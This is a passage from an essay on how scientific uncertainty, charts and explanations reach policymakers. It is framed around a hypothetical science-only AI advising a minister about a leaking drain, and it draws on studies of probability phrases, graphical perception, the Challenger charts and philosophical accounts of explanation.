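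Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, uses the IPCC's guidance to argue against Rudner and Douglas. Their argument depends on the premise that scientists must give policymakers unhedged answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer". Betz replies that scientists can hedge. They can report results for several models and significance levels, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from barely understanding a process to having a full probability distribution for a quantity, and recommends a different kind of statement for each.

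Douglas had already objected that hedged statements can be wrong too. Someone has to judge that the estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough, and she regards it as a moral judgement to say that some remaining uncertainty is unimportant. Betz accepts that any statement could be false. But he thinks scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as facts that policymakers already take for granted without managing inductive risk, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia.

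Betz is right that an adviser can always find a statement that is safe enough, but safer statements are less informative. "More likely than not" is true of the drain, but a minister who has a quote for £11 million needs to know whether the chance is above 55%, and the phrase fits 51% as well as it fits 66%. Advisers also have to decide how far to weaken a claim, a choice that *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) discusses for the IPCC. IPCC authors can often state a narrow range with less confidence or a wide one with more. Similarly, the AI's engineers might have medium confidence in 64–68% and high confidence in 50–80%. The wide range is enough for the minister to decide if the drain costs £2 million, but not if it costs £11 million, because the range includes chances below 55%.

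In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, the philosopher Stephen John replies that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims for its readers, so the argument from inductive risk still applies to it. Betz concedes that policymakers might ignore advice that is too careful and nuanced, and says that this needs more study. Betz's answer and Steele's are therefore largely compatible. Someone has to pick a side of the 66% line because the form is short and the minister has twenty minutes, not because the evidence about the drain requires it.

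### Printing the whole distribution

A science-only AI could give its full probability distribution over every quantity it has studied, and never use a word like "likely". A computer can easily print a thousand probabilities, which is more than a human adviser could recite.

Printing the distribution works much as Jeffrey hoped if officials have a table of costs and losses, because software can then find the best action without anyone declaring whether the drain is leaking. But the minister still reads half a page. Whoever writes it has to pick a phrase or a number, so a civil servant makes the choice Steele described, instead of the AI.

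That gain matters because the civil servant may know the contractor's price, and parliament can hold the ministry responsible for the choice. The AI's engineers also don't have to give it any information about ministers. But the civil servant can now steer the decision, as a human scientist could have, because at £15 million the word "likely" gets the drain dug out and "66%" doesn't. An auditor could catch this fairly easily by comparing the phrase with the number in the file.

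The other difficulty is that no distribution in the file covers everything that could happen, and engineers usually leave out causes of failure that they consider too improbable to model. Suppose they drop anything below 1%, including a 0.5% chance that the drain collapses suddenly and destroys the embankment, at a cost of £2 billion. That chance adds £10 million to the expected loss, enough to justify digging at any price in the table. Whether 0.5% is negligible depends on what is at stake, as Douglas says, and a civil servant can't account for a risk that was left out of the file. For this reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask climate scientists to report the extreme ends of their distributions.

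To set a sensible cut-off, the engineers need a rough idea of the largest loss that a failure could cause. They don't need to know how people read, what people approve of or how people will react. So the argument from inductive risk still applies to a machine that prints its whole distribution, but only to a small part of the decision problem, which officials can write down in advance.

### How people read words and numbers

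The table of phrases relies on the minister knowing the official scale. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have tested how ordinary readers interpret the phrases in real IPCC sentences. In their largest study, published in 2014, about 11,000 people in 24 countries estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. Readers consistently placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely", which means at least 90% on the IPCC's scale. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority gave a figure in that range, and most took it to mean around 70%.

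Some participants saw numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This brought their estimates closer to the official meaning, and for the most extreme phrases it doubled the share of answers that agreed with the scale. The pattern was similar in every country. In an earlier American study, Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change.

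A later experiment with a different scale supports the remedy. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences containing the probability phrases that American intelligence agencies use. Without any guide, 32% of interpretations matched the official ranges. With the range in brackets after each phrase, 66% did. Putting the ranges in a table that readers had to click to open, or in a note that appeared when they hovered over the phrase, made little difference. The numbers therefore need to be in the sentence itself.

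Some of the average pull towards 50% may be noise, because someone who answers carelessly about a "very likely" event can be 90 points too low but at most 10 points too high. Most participants were also members of the public, with no adviser to ask and nothing to decide, so ministers may read the phrase differently. But if ministers do read "very likely" as 70%, then under the rule that Blessenohl and Sarikaya propose, an adviser who wanted a minister to believe 66% might do best to write "very likely", although the official scale reserves the phrase for 90% or more. Blessenohl and Sarikaya recognize the general problem that their rule can seem to require lying.

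Readers can also misinterpret numbers, especially when they have to combine them. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students a set of problems, including one about breast cancer screening. In one version, 1% of women have the disease, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. Students had to work out how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. Another version used natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The answer, 8 out of 103 or just under 8%, is much easier to see in the second version. Across all the problems, the students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

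The effect has held up, though most people still answer incorrectly. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 studies and found that about 4% of answers were correct when problems used probabilities, and 24% when they used natural frequencies. Critics think the counts help because they show how the smaller groups fit inside the larger one, and that other ways of showing this can work too. Either way, the benefit applies to problems that combine several pieces of information, such as working out what a flood alarm means when most alarms are false. It doesn't follow that "1 in 40" is clearer than "2.5%". Nor does it follow that describing the drain as 66 leaking drains out of 100 would help, since there is only one drain and someone would have to explain what the other 99 are.

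Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including a replication with a national sample and an experiment on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

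This is a good reason for a ministry to print "64–68%" instead of "there is some uncertainty". But the official figures in the experiments were fairly precise, and people may respond differently to weak evidence. In experiments on COVID-19 advice, Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that people trusted information less when a label said the quality of the evidence was low. That may be the right response, since weak evidence arguably deserves less trust.

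Decision makers can also trust a range without using it. Blessenohl and Sarikaya describe research by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville in which policymakers tended to ignore how uncertain an estimate was, and changed their minds more after good news than after bad. Ignoring the width of a range does very little harm when the range is 64–68%, but a minister who ignores the width of 30–95% might build an embankment when she should have paid for a survey.

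### What a convention can settle

People can fix much of this by agreeing in advance what each phrase means and requiring the number to appear beside it. They can also require advisers to report both the chance that the drain is leaking and the chance that it isn't. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this because people react more badly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. For borderline cases, they can agree on a rule, for example to use the phrase that fits the middle of the range. The middle of 64–68% is 66%, exactly on the boundary, so they would also need a rule for ties, but any rule will do if the number is reported too.

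A convention like this can incorporate knowledge about readers even if the AI has none. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) proposed basing the official ranges on what readers already take the phrases to mean. In a later talk to the IPCC, Budescu gave 60–85% as an example of a range for "likely". The drain would then clearly count as "likely", but a finding of 58–62% would fall partly below the new lower limit.

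Conventions for reporting certainty also need to be updated. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC reports, notes that the panel had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. An AI that followed the rules mechanically would be consistent, but it would repeat any mistake in them every time.

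Some conventions also account for the consequences of error. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, sets the colour of its warnings using a grid of how likely the weather is and how much harm it would do, so an improbable but very destructive storm can get the same yellow warning as a probable but milder one. The grid builds in Rudner's judgement, so forecasters don't have to make it again for each storm. This works because storms are common and the people who need warnings want much the same thing from them.

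Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that official thresholds could work for scientific advice in general, because precise rules would require elected officials to accept trade-offs that many of them reject, while loose rules would leave scientists to fall back on their own values. This is a good objection to a rule about when to declare a drain safe, but a much weaker one to a rule that only fixes what "likely" means, because an official who sees "likely (64–68%)" can still apply any trade-off she wants.

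The threshold for acting on a result has to be set as part of the decision, separately from the report of how certain the result is. If the contractor raises the price of digging from £11 million to £15 million, the minister should change her mind about the drain, even though the AI's file and the phrase on the form have not changed.

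## Charts, tables and decision aids

The half page that reaches the minister could include a picture instead of a phrase. A designer could use the same numbers to show the chance of flooding at each stretch of embankment as bars, circles or a map with darker shades where flooding is more likely. If one of these formats were best for everybody, the AI could always use it and would need no information about the minister for this step.

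### What most eyes have in common

In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill measured how accurately people read quantities from pictures. They asked participants to compare marks on a page, for example by estimating what percentage one bar was of another, and recorded the errors. *Let's Get Vysical* (2023) gives their ranking, from most to least accurate: position along a common scale, position along separate but identical scales, length, direction, angle, slope, area, volume, shading and colour saturation. Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock later repeated the work with online participants, and the order largely held, according to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026).

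Suppose the weakest stretch of embankment has a 2.5% chance of flooding each year and each of the others has a 0.5% chance. If the designer draws bars from a common baseline, the minister sees one bar five times as tall as the rest. If the designer draws circles, one has five times the area of the others, but people tend to underestimate differences in area. A rule of thumb from psychology is that apparent area grows as the real area to the power of 0.7, so the big circle would look only about three times as large (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1). If the designer uses shades of blue, the minister can tell which stretch is worst but not by how much.

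Cleveland and McGill's ranking of how accurately people read different kinds of graphics concerns eyesight, not beliefs, so somebody can write it down once for everyone. Jock Mackinlay turned it into rules that let software choose a chart design automatically, as *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) recounts. A science-only AI could pass its numbers to such a program without learning that bars work better than circles.

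The order reflects only how accurately people compare values, though, and the minister may need something else. If she has to decide which streets to evacuate, a map will help her more than bars, although a map relies on colour. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* points to recent evidence that the best design depends on the task and on how the data are spread out. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) adds that an average order can hide large differences between individuals. About one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green. Designers can allow for this, again without knowing who the reader is, by never relying on the difference between those colours.

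### The hurricane cone

People's expectations of pictures also cause problems with one of the most familiar graphics in American weather news. The US National Hurricane Center publishes maps that show a storm's expected track inside a cone that widens with time. Forecasters make the cone by drawing circles around the predicted positions of the storm's centre and joining them up. *The importance of ensemble techniques for operational space weather forecasting* (2018) notes that the sizes of the circles come from five years of past forecast errors. Each circle is large enough to have contained the centre about two times in three.

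*Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) lists the radii of the circles used to draw the Atlantic forecast cone in 2023 as 26 nautical miles for forecasts 12 hours ahead and 205 for forecasts five days ahead. These radii were the same for every Atlantic storm that year, so the width of the cone depends on how wrong forecasters have usually been, not on the size of the storm.

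The width of a hurricane forecast cone shows uncertainty about the storm's track. The cone widens almost eightfold over five days because the track is harder to predict further ahead, and its three-day radius fell from 128 nautical miles in 2013 to 99 in 2023 as forecasts improved. A reader who mistook the width for the storm's size would conclude that the storm was going to grow and that hurricanes had been shrinking over the decade.

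In experiments published in 2017, Lace Padilla and colleagues showed non-experts hurricane forecasts drawn either as a cone or as a set of separate tracks, each a path the storm might take. Some features of the cone led people to misread it as showing the storm's size. The tracks gave them a better sense of how the probabilities were spread out, but when the question concerned a single place, people could give too much weight to any one track that ran through it. Padilla and colleagues thought the tracks a promising alternative, but concluded that the choice of display should depend on what the viewer has to do.

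Journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) discussed replacing the cone on hurricane forecast maps with a colour gradient showing the probability of hurricane-force winds in each region, or with the storm paths from 1,000 simulations. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes compromises that summarize all the simulations and add a few typical or extreme paths.

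The map of wind probabilities uses colour, which Cleveland and McGill rank last for accuracy, but it may still be the best choice for a family deciding whether to leave. A rough estimate of the risk on their own street is more useful to them than an exact reading of where the storm's centre might go. To choose the right display, a designer needs to know what the reader is deciding, as well as how hurricanes behave and how the eye works.

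The flood map of the valley could cause a similar misunderstanding. If the AI shades every street with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, people just outside the edge may believe they are safe, even though their chance might be 0.9%. The AI couldn't learn about this problem from the river data, but officials who had seen people misread the cone might think to fade the edge of the shading.

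### Reading the lines but not the graph

A reader can read every value on a chart correctly and still misunderstand the chart. A graph in the IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers showed global temperature as a single line for the twentieth century that split into several coloured lines for the twenty-first. Three of these stood for scenarios, which were different assumptions about how societies would develop and how much greenhouse gas they would emit. The shading around each line showed how much the climate models' results differed for that scenario. Grey bars at the side showed the experts' overall range for six scenarios. The graph combined uncertainty about what people will do with uncertainty about how the climate will respond.

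McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, tested this graph in interviews with 43 people, including members of parliament, government administrators, journalists, graphic designers and academics. Three were climate scientists, and none of the other 40 could clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Many assumed that each coloured line was a different climate model, so they attributed the whole spread between the lines to the models. Much of that spread came from choices that parliaments could influence. One Swiss member of parliament concluded that it would be "impossible to model the climate with any level of accuracy".

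The 40 non-experts could mostly read the graph, averaging 0.76 out of 1 on tasks such as reading a temperature off the axis. Scores for understanding what the graph meant were much lower, averaging 0.29 even with the climate scientists included.

Most non-experts mistook the lowest line on the graph for the best outcome, because nobody wants global warming. It showed what would happen if greenhouse gas concentrations had stayed at their 2000 level, an idealized case rather than a policy anyone could choose. Some also thought the designers had used red to mean "bad".

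Following readers' preferences might not have produced a better graph. All the decision makers and communication experts wanted to delete the grey bars because they found them confusing. But the climate scientists considered the bars highly relevant to policy because the bars showed the full expert assessment.

McMahon and colleagues interviewed volunteers about a single graph and did not test an improved version, so their study doesn't show which change would work. They recommend testing graphs on the intended audience before publication. A ministry could do this for a science-only AI by trying draft charts on a dozen officials and correcting the template. The AI would learn nothing about officials as long as its engineers kept the test results out of its training. Rewarding the AI for charts that officials said they understood would bring back the problem that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

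Software might replace some of the test readers. *Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested language models that can process images on Cleveland and McGill's tasks, to compare them with people. A designer could use a model that matched human performance on these tasks to find circles that look too much alike. But McMahon and colleagues' interviewees were good at reading values, so the IPCC graph would have passed a test of that skill. To predict that a politician would mistake the coloured lines for models, the software would need information about what politicians expect, which would make it a human model too.

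### The Challenger charts

Perhaps the most famous claim about the power of a chart concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The joints of its booster rockets depended on rubber seals called O-rings, and cold makes rubber stiff. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended against flying. The forecast was 26–29°F (about −3 to −2°C), and they had calculated that the rings were at 53°F on the coldest previous launch. Their managers agreed at first, but after NASA asked them to reconsider, they approved the launch despite the engineers' protests.

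In *Visual Explanations* (1997), the design theorist Edward Tufte blamed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the engineers' 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. The engineers concentrated on two launches in which hot gas had blown past a sealing ring, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, so others could object that the same thing happened in warm weather.

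Tufte drew the chart he thought the Challenger engineers should have used, with temperature along the bottom and an index of O-ring damage up the side. Damage rises as temperature falls, and the forecast for the launch lies far to the left of every point. If the engineers had shown this chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* repeats the claim without hedging and says the chart would have saved the crew.

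Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn the chart, because they knew the temperature of the rings for only two of the shuttle's flights. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued against the launch, had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received none of it.

They also think Tufte's chart has the wrong quantities on both axes. His damage index adds together several kinds of damage, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. After the 53°F launch, they had found grease burnt black along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of another. After the 75°F launch, they found only light grey traces, along arcs of 30 to 40 degrees. The engineers saw the warm flight as consistent with more gas escaping in the cold. On the temperature axis, Tufte mixed ring temperatures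 with air temperatures, which could differ by 11°F.

The people at the meeting already knew about the danger. Robison and colleagues say that NASA had known about the problems with the seals since August 1985 and had decided to keep flying while engineers worked on a new design. The engineers expected to have to show only that a cold launch was riskier than usual, but they had to prove that it would fail.

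Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply is convincing about who deserves the blame, though less so about whether a better chart could have helped. If NASA had supplied the temperatures, a scatterplot might have changed some minds, but we can't know. Even with only two flights to compare, the engineers might have answered the objection about warm weather by drawing the black and grey grease. Robison and colleagues accept that the engineers could have presented their case better.

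Still, no plot of past flights could have proved that the O-rings would fail at 29°F, because no shuttle had flown with rings near that temperature. Tufte's chart offers no proof of safety either, so it would have been enough to stop the launch if managers required such proof, but not if they would cancel only on proof of failure. An AI drawing the chart would need information on which standard its readers were applying, or officials would need to settle the standard first.

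### Putting options side by side

The Challenger dispute can't isolate the effect of presentation, but an experiment can. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, recruited 191 officials from 22 US federal agencies, most of them fairly senior. Each read about six imaginary government programmes and gave the highest price at which they would fund each one. The descriptions stated how many people the programme reached, what it achieved and how long the effects lasted. Toma and Bell multiplied these together to get a single measure of impact. If a programme reaches a million people, makes 10% of them click on an advertisement for a health group, leads 1 in 100 of those to join, and lasts a year, its impact is

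1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years

Elasticity measures how strongly the officials' prices responded to impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that a programme with 100 times the impact got 100 times the price. The officials' elasticity was 0.33.

Two decision aids raised the elasticity. One showed two versions of a programme side by side on screen. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible price into an annual cost per person helped. The table shows what each elasticity implies for a programme with 100 times the impact of another.

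| How officials saw the programme | Elasticity | Price for 100 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | About 5 times as high |
| With the impact calculator | 0.53 | About 11 times as high |
| Side by side | 0.59 | About 15 times as high |
| (Fully proportional) | 1 | 100 times as high |

The calculator added no new facts, since officials could have done the sums themselves. Their low sensitivity without it was therefore due partly to the difficulty of the arithmetic, not only to preference. The aids also worked on 500 members of the public, who started from an elasticity of 0.21. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports increases of 0.25 for the side-by-side display and 0.17 for the calculator. Using both together roughly doubled the effect.

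These effects are large for such simple devices, and neither device requires the AI to model any particular official. Once officials had supplied the costs, a science-only AI could place "raise the embankment" next to "dredge the river" and show the cost per house protected for each.

The experiment shows that officials responded more to impact, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. An official may have good reason not to pay 100 times as much for 100 times the impact, for instance if the smaller programme helps people who are much worse off. The calculator also contains a value judgement, because it treats ten years of benefit for one person as equal to one year for ten people. However, anyone can inspect the formula and object to it.

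The side-by-side display needs closer scrutiny. The paired programmes in the experiment differed in only one feature, which made the difference easy to see. Someone has to choose what to show next to the embankment, and a £20 million scheme may look cheaper beside a £60 million one than beside a £5 million one. Only 13% of the officials invited completed the survey, and their answers did not affect any real budget.

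### How officials change their minds

A display can make a finding easy to compare, but readers may still give it the wrong weight. Blessenohl and Sarikaya point out that policymakers tend to overlook the width of a range and to respond more to good news than to bad. Their source is *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023), which reports an experiment with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were development staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme would increase school enrolment, saw new results, and estimated again.

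Vivalt and Coville compared the changes with those of an ideal reasoner, who would follow the rule

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

*k* = *v*ₒ / (*v*ₒ + *v*ᵣ)

Here *v*ₒ is the variance of the old estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is, and *v*ᵣ is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects an increase of 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If the two are equally uncertain, *k* is 1/2 and the official should raise the estimate to 3. If the study's margin of error is three times as wide as the official's, its variance is nine times as large, so *k* is 1/10 and the official should raise the estimate only to 2.2. Someone who ignored the margin of error would change the estimate by the same amount in both cases.

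The evidence that participants favoured good news was stronger than the evidence that they neglected the margin of error, and not every statistical test detected that neglect. They took some account of the margin when they divided a small sum of real money between programmes, giving 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers if the results had wide margins. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an ideal reasoner, and would be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the policymakers, so a minister's scientific advisers may not correct these mistakes.

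Presentation made some difference here too. People came closer to the ideal when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. They also responded more to new information when the display added the range containing the middle half of the values. A ministry could require the sample size and this range in every report, just as it could require a number next to the word "likely".

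Reporting sample sizes is only a partial remedy, however. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, showed Brazilian municipal officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. When one study had 10.9 times as many participants as another, the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs. Under some simplifying assumptions, an ideal reasoner would have given it 10.9 times as much. A large sample can also be misleading, since 10,000 readings from a faulty river gauge may be worse than ten from a good one.

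### From a changed mind to a changed policy

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether research can change what governments do. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were due to attend a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained the research findings without jargon or tables of statistics and gave the mayors a short written brief. About 38% of those invited came.

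Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers asked the municipalities whether they sent reminder letters. Where the team had not invited the mayor, 32% did. Attending the session raised this share by about 10 percentage points, although the plausible range runs from roughly zero to 21. Mayors and tax officials in the invited group also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked.

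The study by Hjort and colleagues is good evidence that an explained finding can reach people in power and affect what they do, but weak evidence that the explanation itself mattered. They compared the session with no session rather than a badly designed one, and they say they can't rule out that a bare recommendation would have worked as well. Reminder letters are also cheap, easy to send and hardly controversial, unlike a new embankment that requires demolishing houses.

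How controversial a subject is strongly affects how decision makers read figures about it. In survey experiments for *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) asked 954 Danish politicians to judge from simple figures which of two providers of a public service was doing better. When the politicians knew that one provider was public and the other private, many interpreted the figures to suit what they already thought about privatization. More evidence strengthened this tendency, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the opposite. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern in all three cases tested, and largely the same results among ordinary voters.

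Hjort and colleagues had found no such bias on average among their Brazilian officials, most likely because reminder letters are rarely controversial among politicians, while privatization divides parties. If the minister has no strong view about embankments, a side-by-side table may be enough to help her choose. If she won her seat by promising to dredge the river, she may find a reason to doubt any table that favours the embankment, and adding rows could make her more committed to dredging.

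When a minister has to choose between dredging and an alternative, her staff could show her the costs and risks of "option A" and "option B", ask which she prefers, and only then tell her which is dredging. They could do the same for every decision, so nobody would need to know what she had promised or give the AI any information about her. She might guess from the costs, and she could still change her answer afterwards.

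Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, doubt that evidence has much effect on politicians in the short term. They argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few politicians can stay credible if they deny unambiguous evidence for years. They therefore expect evidence to change attitudes eventually, but the valley may flood before that happens.

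## Explaining a result to someone outside the field

Figures can convince a decision maker that something is true without explaining why. Suppose part of the embankment slumps before anyone has dug out the disused drain, and water reaches the town. The AI works out that water moving through the drain carried away the soil above it. An engineer has to rebuild the embankment, a finance minister has to pay for it, and a judge will hear the residents' claim against the water company that closed the drain in the 1970s. All three ask why the embankment slumped.

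Philosophers of science have defended two views of explanation. On one view, a result has one correct explanation, so a science-only AI could write it once and give everyone the same copy. On the other, an explanation is always an answer to somebody's question, so the AI can't explain anything until someone tells it the question.

### One explanation for everybody

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with the most influential version of the view that explanations do not depend on who asks. For Hempel, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular facts, and the deduction is the same for every reader. For example, someone who knows how much water pressure a soil can withstand, and that the pressure around a drain was higher, can deduce that the soil there would give way.

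But some deductions of this kind explain nothing. The height of a tower and the angle of the sun explain the length of the tower's shadow. The same laws let us deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the tower is that tall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore required an explanation to describe the real processes that produced the event. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), he says that on this view, to search for explanations is to search for underlying mechanisms, and the form of the question is not very important.

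Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, describes a complete explanation, which he calls an "ideal explanatory text." For the slump, this text would list every cause that led to it and every cause of those causes, describe the mechanism at each step, and derive every law involved. If time had no beginning, the text would be infinitely long. Railton accepts that nobody could write it, and thinks scientists aim instead to be able to produce any part of it when needed.

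On this account, a short statement explains an event to the extent that it answers questions about what the full text contains. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" gives a small but important part of the full text, which would also cover radioactive decay and how Geiger counters work.

So even if the explanation exists independently of any reader, someone still has to choose an excerpt. Railton says a fuller explanation may be out of place because the audience is "too well-versed, not well-versed enough, not interested enough, or short on time". His measure of how much an excerpt explains also assumes a reader who understands every term in the text but doesn't know what it says. "Pore pressure exceeded the weight of the overlying fill" would tell such a reader a lot. The engineer is roughly that reader, but the finance minister doesn't know the terms.

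A science-only AI could produce only some of the excerpts, because Railton's text covers human history as well as soil. He expects historians and anthropologists to fill in parts of it alongside chemists and geologists. The company's reason for leaving the drain empty belongs in the text, and the judge may need it more than any of the physics.

### An answer to somebody's question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things determine which question someone is asking:

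Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

A why-question has three parts. The topic, *P*, is the fact to be explained. The contrast class, *X*, contains that fact and the alternatives the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than the pear, or rather than refusing it. The relevance relation, *R*, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that the body needs oxygen.

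The engineer, the finance minister and the judge use the same words to ask different questions.

| Reader | Why did it slump, rather than what? | What counts as a reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | One of the other stretches slumping | A physical difference between stretches | The drain runs under this one |
| Finance minister | Slumping in an earlier winter | A change from one winter to another | The river stayed high for three weeks |
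| Judge | Holding, as it would have if everyone had met their legal duties | A breach of a duty | The company did not fill the drain when it closed it |

Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over the alternatives. Suppose the embankment has ten stretches of the same age and, before anyone knew about the drain, each had a 10% chance of slumping first. (As van Fraassen requires, this sets aside the news of which stretch did slump.) If an empty drain makes a stretch ten times as likely as each of the others to slump first, the chance for the stretch that slumped rises to 10/19, or about 53%. The high river increased the danger to all ten stretches in the same proportion, so telling the engineer about it leaves the chance at 10%.

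The finance minister is comparing forty winters, each of which starts with a chance of 1 in 40. The drain was empty in all forty, so that fact doesn't distinguish this winter from the others. But if three weeks of high water make a slump thirteen times as likely, the chance for this winter rises to 13/(13 + 39), or 25%. Both facts are true and belong in Railton's text, but each is an answer to only one of the two questions.

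A science-only AI could do these calculations if someone gave it the list of stretches or winters, neither of which describes anyone's psychology. The judge's question is harder. The AI can establish that the drain would not have leaked if it had been packed with concrete. But no one in the valley packed it, and the company's failure to do so is physically no different from the schoolteacher's. A lawyer has to tell the AI that only the company had a duty to pack it.

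### Can anything count as a reason?

Salmon and Kitcher (1997) object in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987, that this account lets anything explain anything, because van Fraassen's formal theory puts no limit on *R*. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and accepts only the influence of the stars as a reason. Given an ingenious enough astrological theory, a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth would receive the highest possible rating as an explanation.

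A finance minister who blames every failure on the previous government may seem a more realistic example than astrology. If readers could set any standard of relevance they liked, "because the other party was in office" would explain a slump to this minister.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests then select among them, so a request for an astrological explanation fails at the first step. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context. Salmon knew of van Fraassen's remark but thought it insufficient, because the formal theory contains no such restriction and it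 is very hard to say in general what makes a relation relevant.

The reply gives a workable rule for a science-only AI even if it doesn't solve the general problem. The AI can establish which factors made a physical difference to the slump, and a person who knows the question can choose among them. An auditor can then check that each factor in the explanation came from the AI's file, a check that "because the other party was in office" would fail.

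Lloyd and Anderson also argue that scientists would accept the same requests for explanation, give the same answers and judge them in the same way under van Fraassen's account as under one based on Railton's text. They think the two sides disagree about how strong a notion of objectivity to adopt. If they are right, the third premise of the argument from the reader holds for explanations whichever side is correct, because someone always has to know what the reader is asking. But a question like "why this stretch rather than the next one?" is short enough to write on a form, so the AI need not supply this much information about the audience.

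### Why experts explain badly

A form can record a question more easily than it can record what the questioner already knows. Van Fraassen's account includes this background knowledge, since whether a question arises depends on what the people in the conversation accept. A finance minister who pictures an embankment as a solid wall will not see how a drain could wash it away. Engineers' own knowledge makes it harder for them to notice this mistake.

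People who know a result find it hard to judge what others would think without it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called this the curse of knowledge in a 1989 paper. In their experiment, one group of students predicted companies' 1980 earnings from older information. Other students, who had seen the actual earnings, estimated the first group's predictions. Their estimates leaned towards the actual figures, even though they would have earned more by ignoring what they knew. Trading in an experimental market reduced the error by about half.

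A year later, Elizabeth Newton described a simpler demonstration in her Stanford doctoral dissertation. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, predicted that listeners would succeed about half the time. The listeners heard only knocking and named three of 120 songs, or 2.5%.

The gap is too large to be due to chance over 120 attempts, but tapping gives listeners almost none of the information that an ordinary explanation would. When Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002) had people say ambiguous sentences aloud, the speakers also overestimated how often listeners understood them, but by much less than the tappers had. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated an experiment in which people who knew where an object was predicted where someone who didn't know would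 look for it. They also found that people's own knowledge biased their predictions, but estimated that the bias was less than half as large as the original study had reported.

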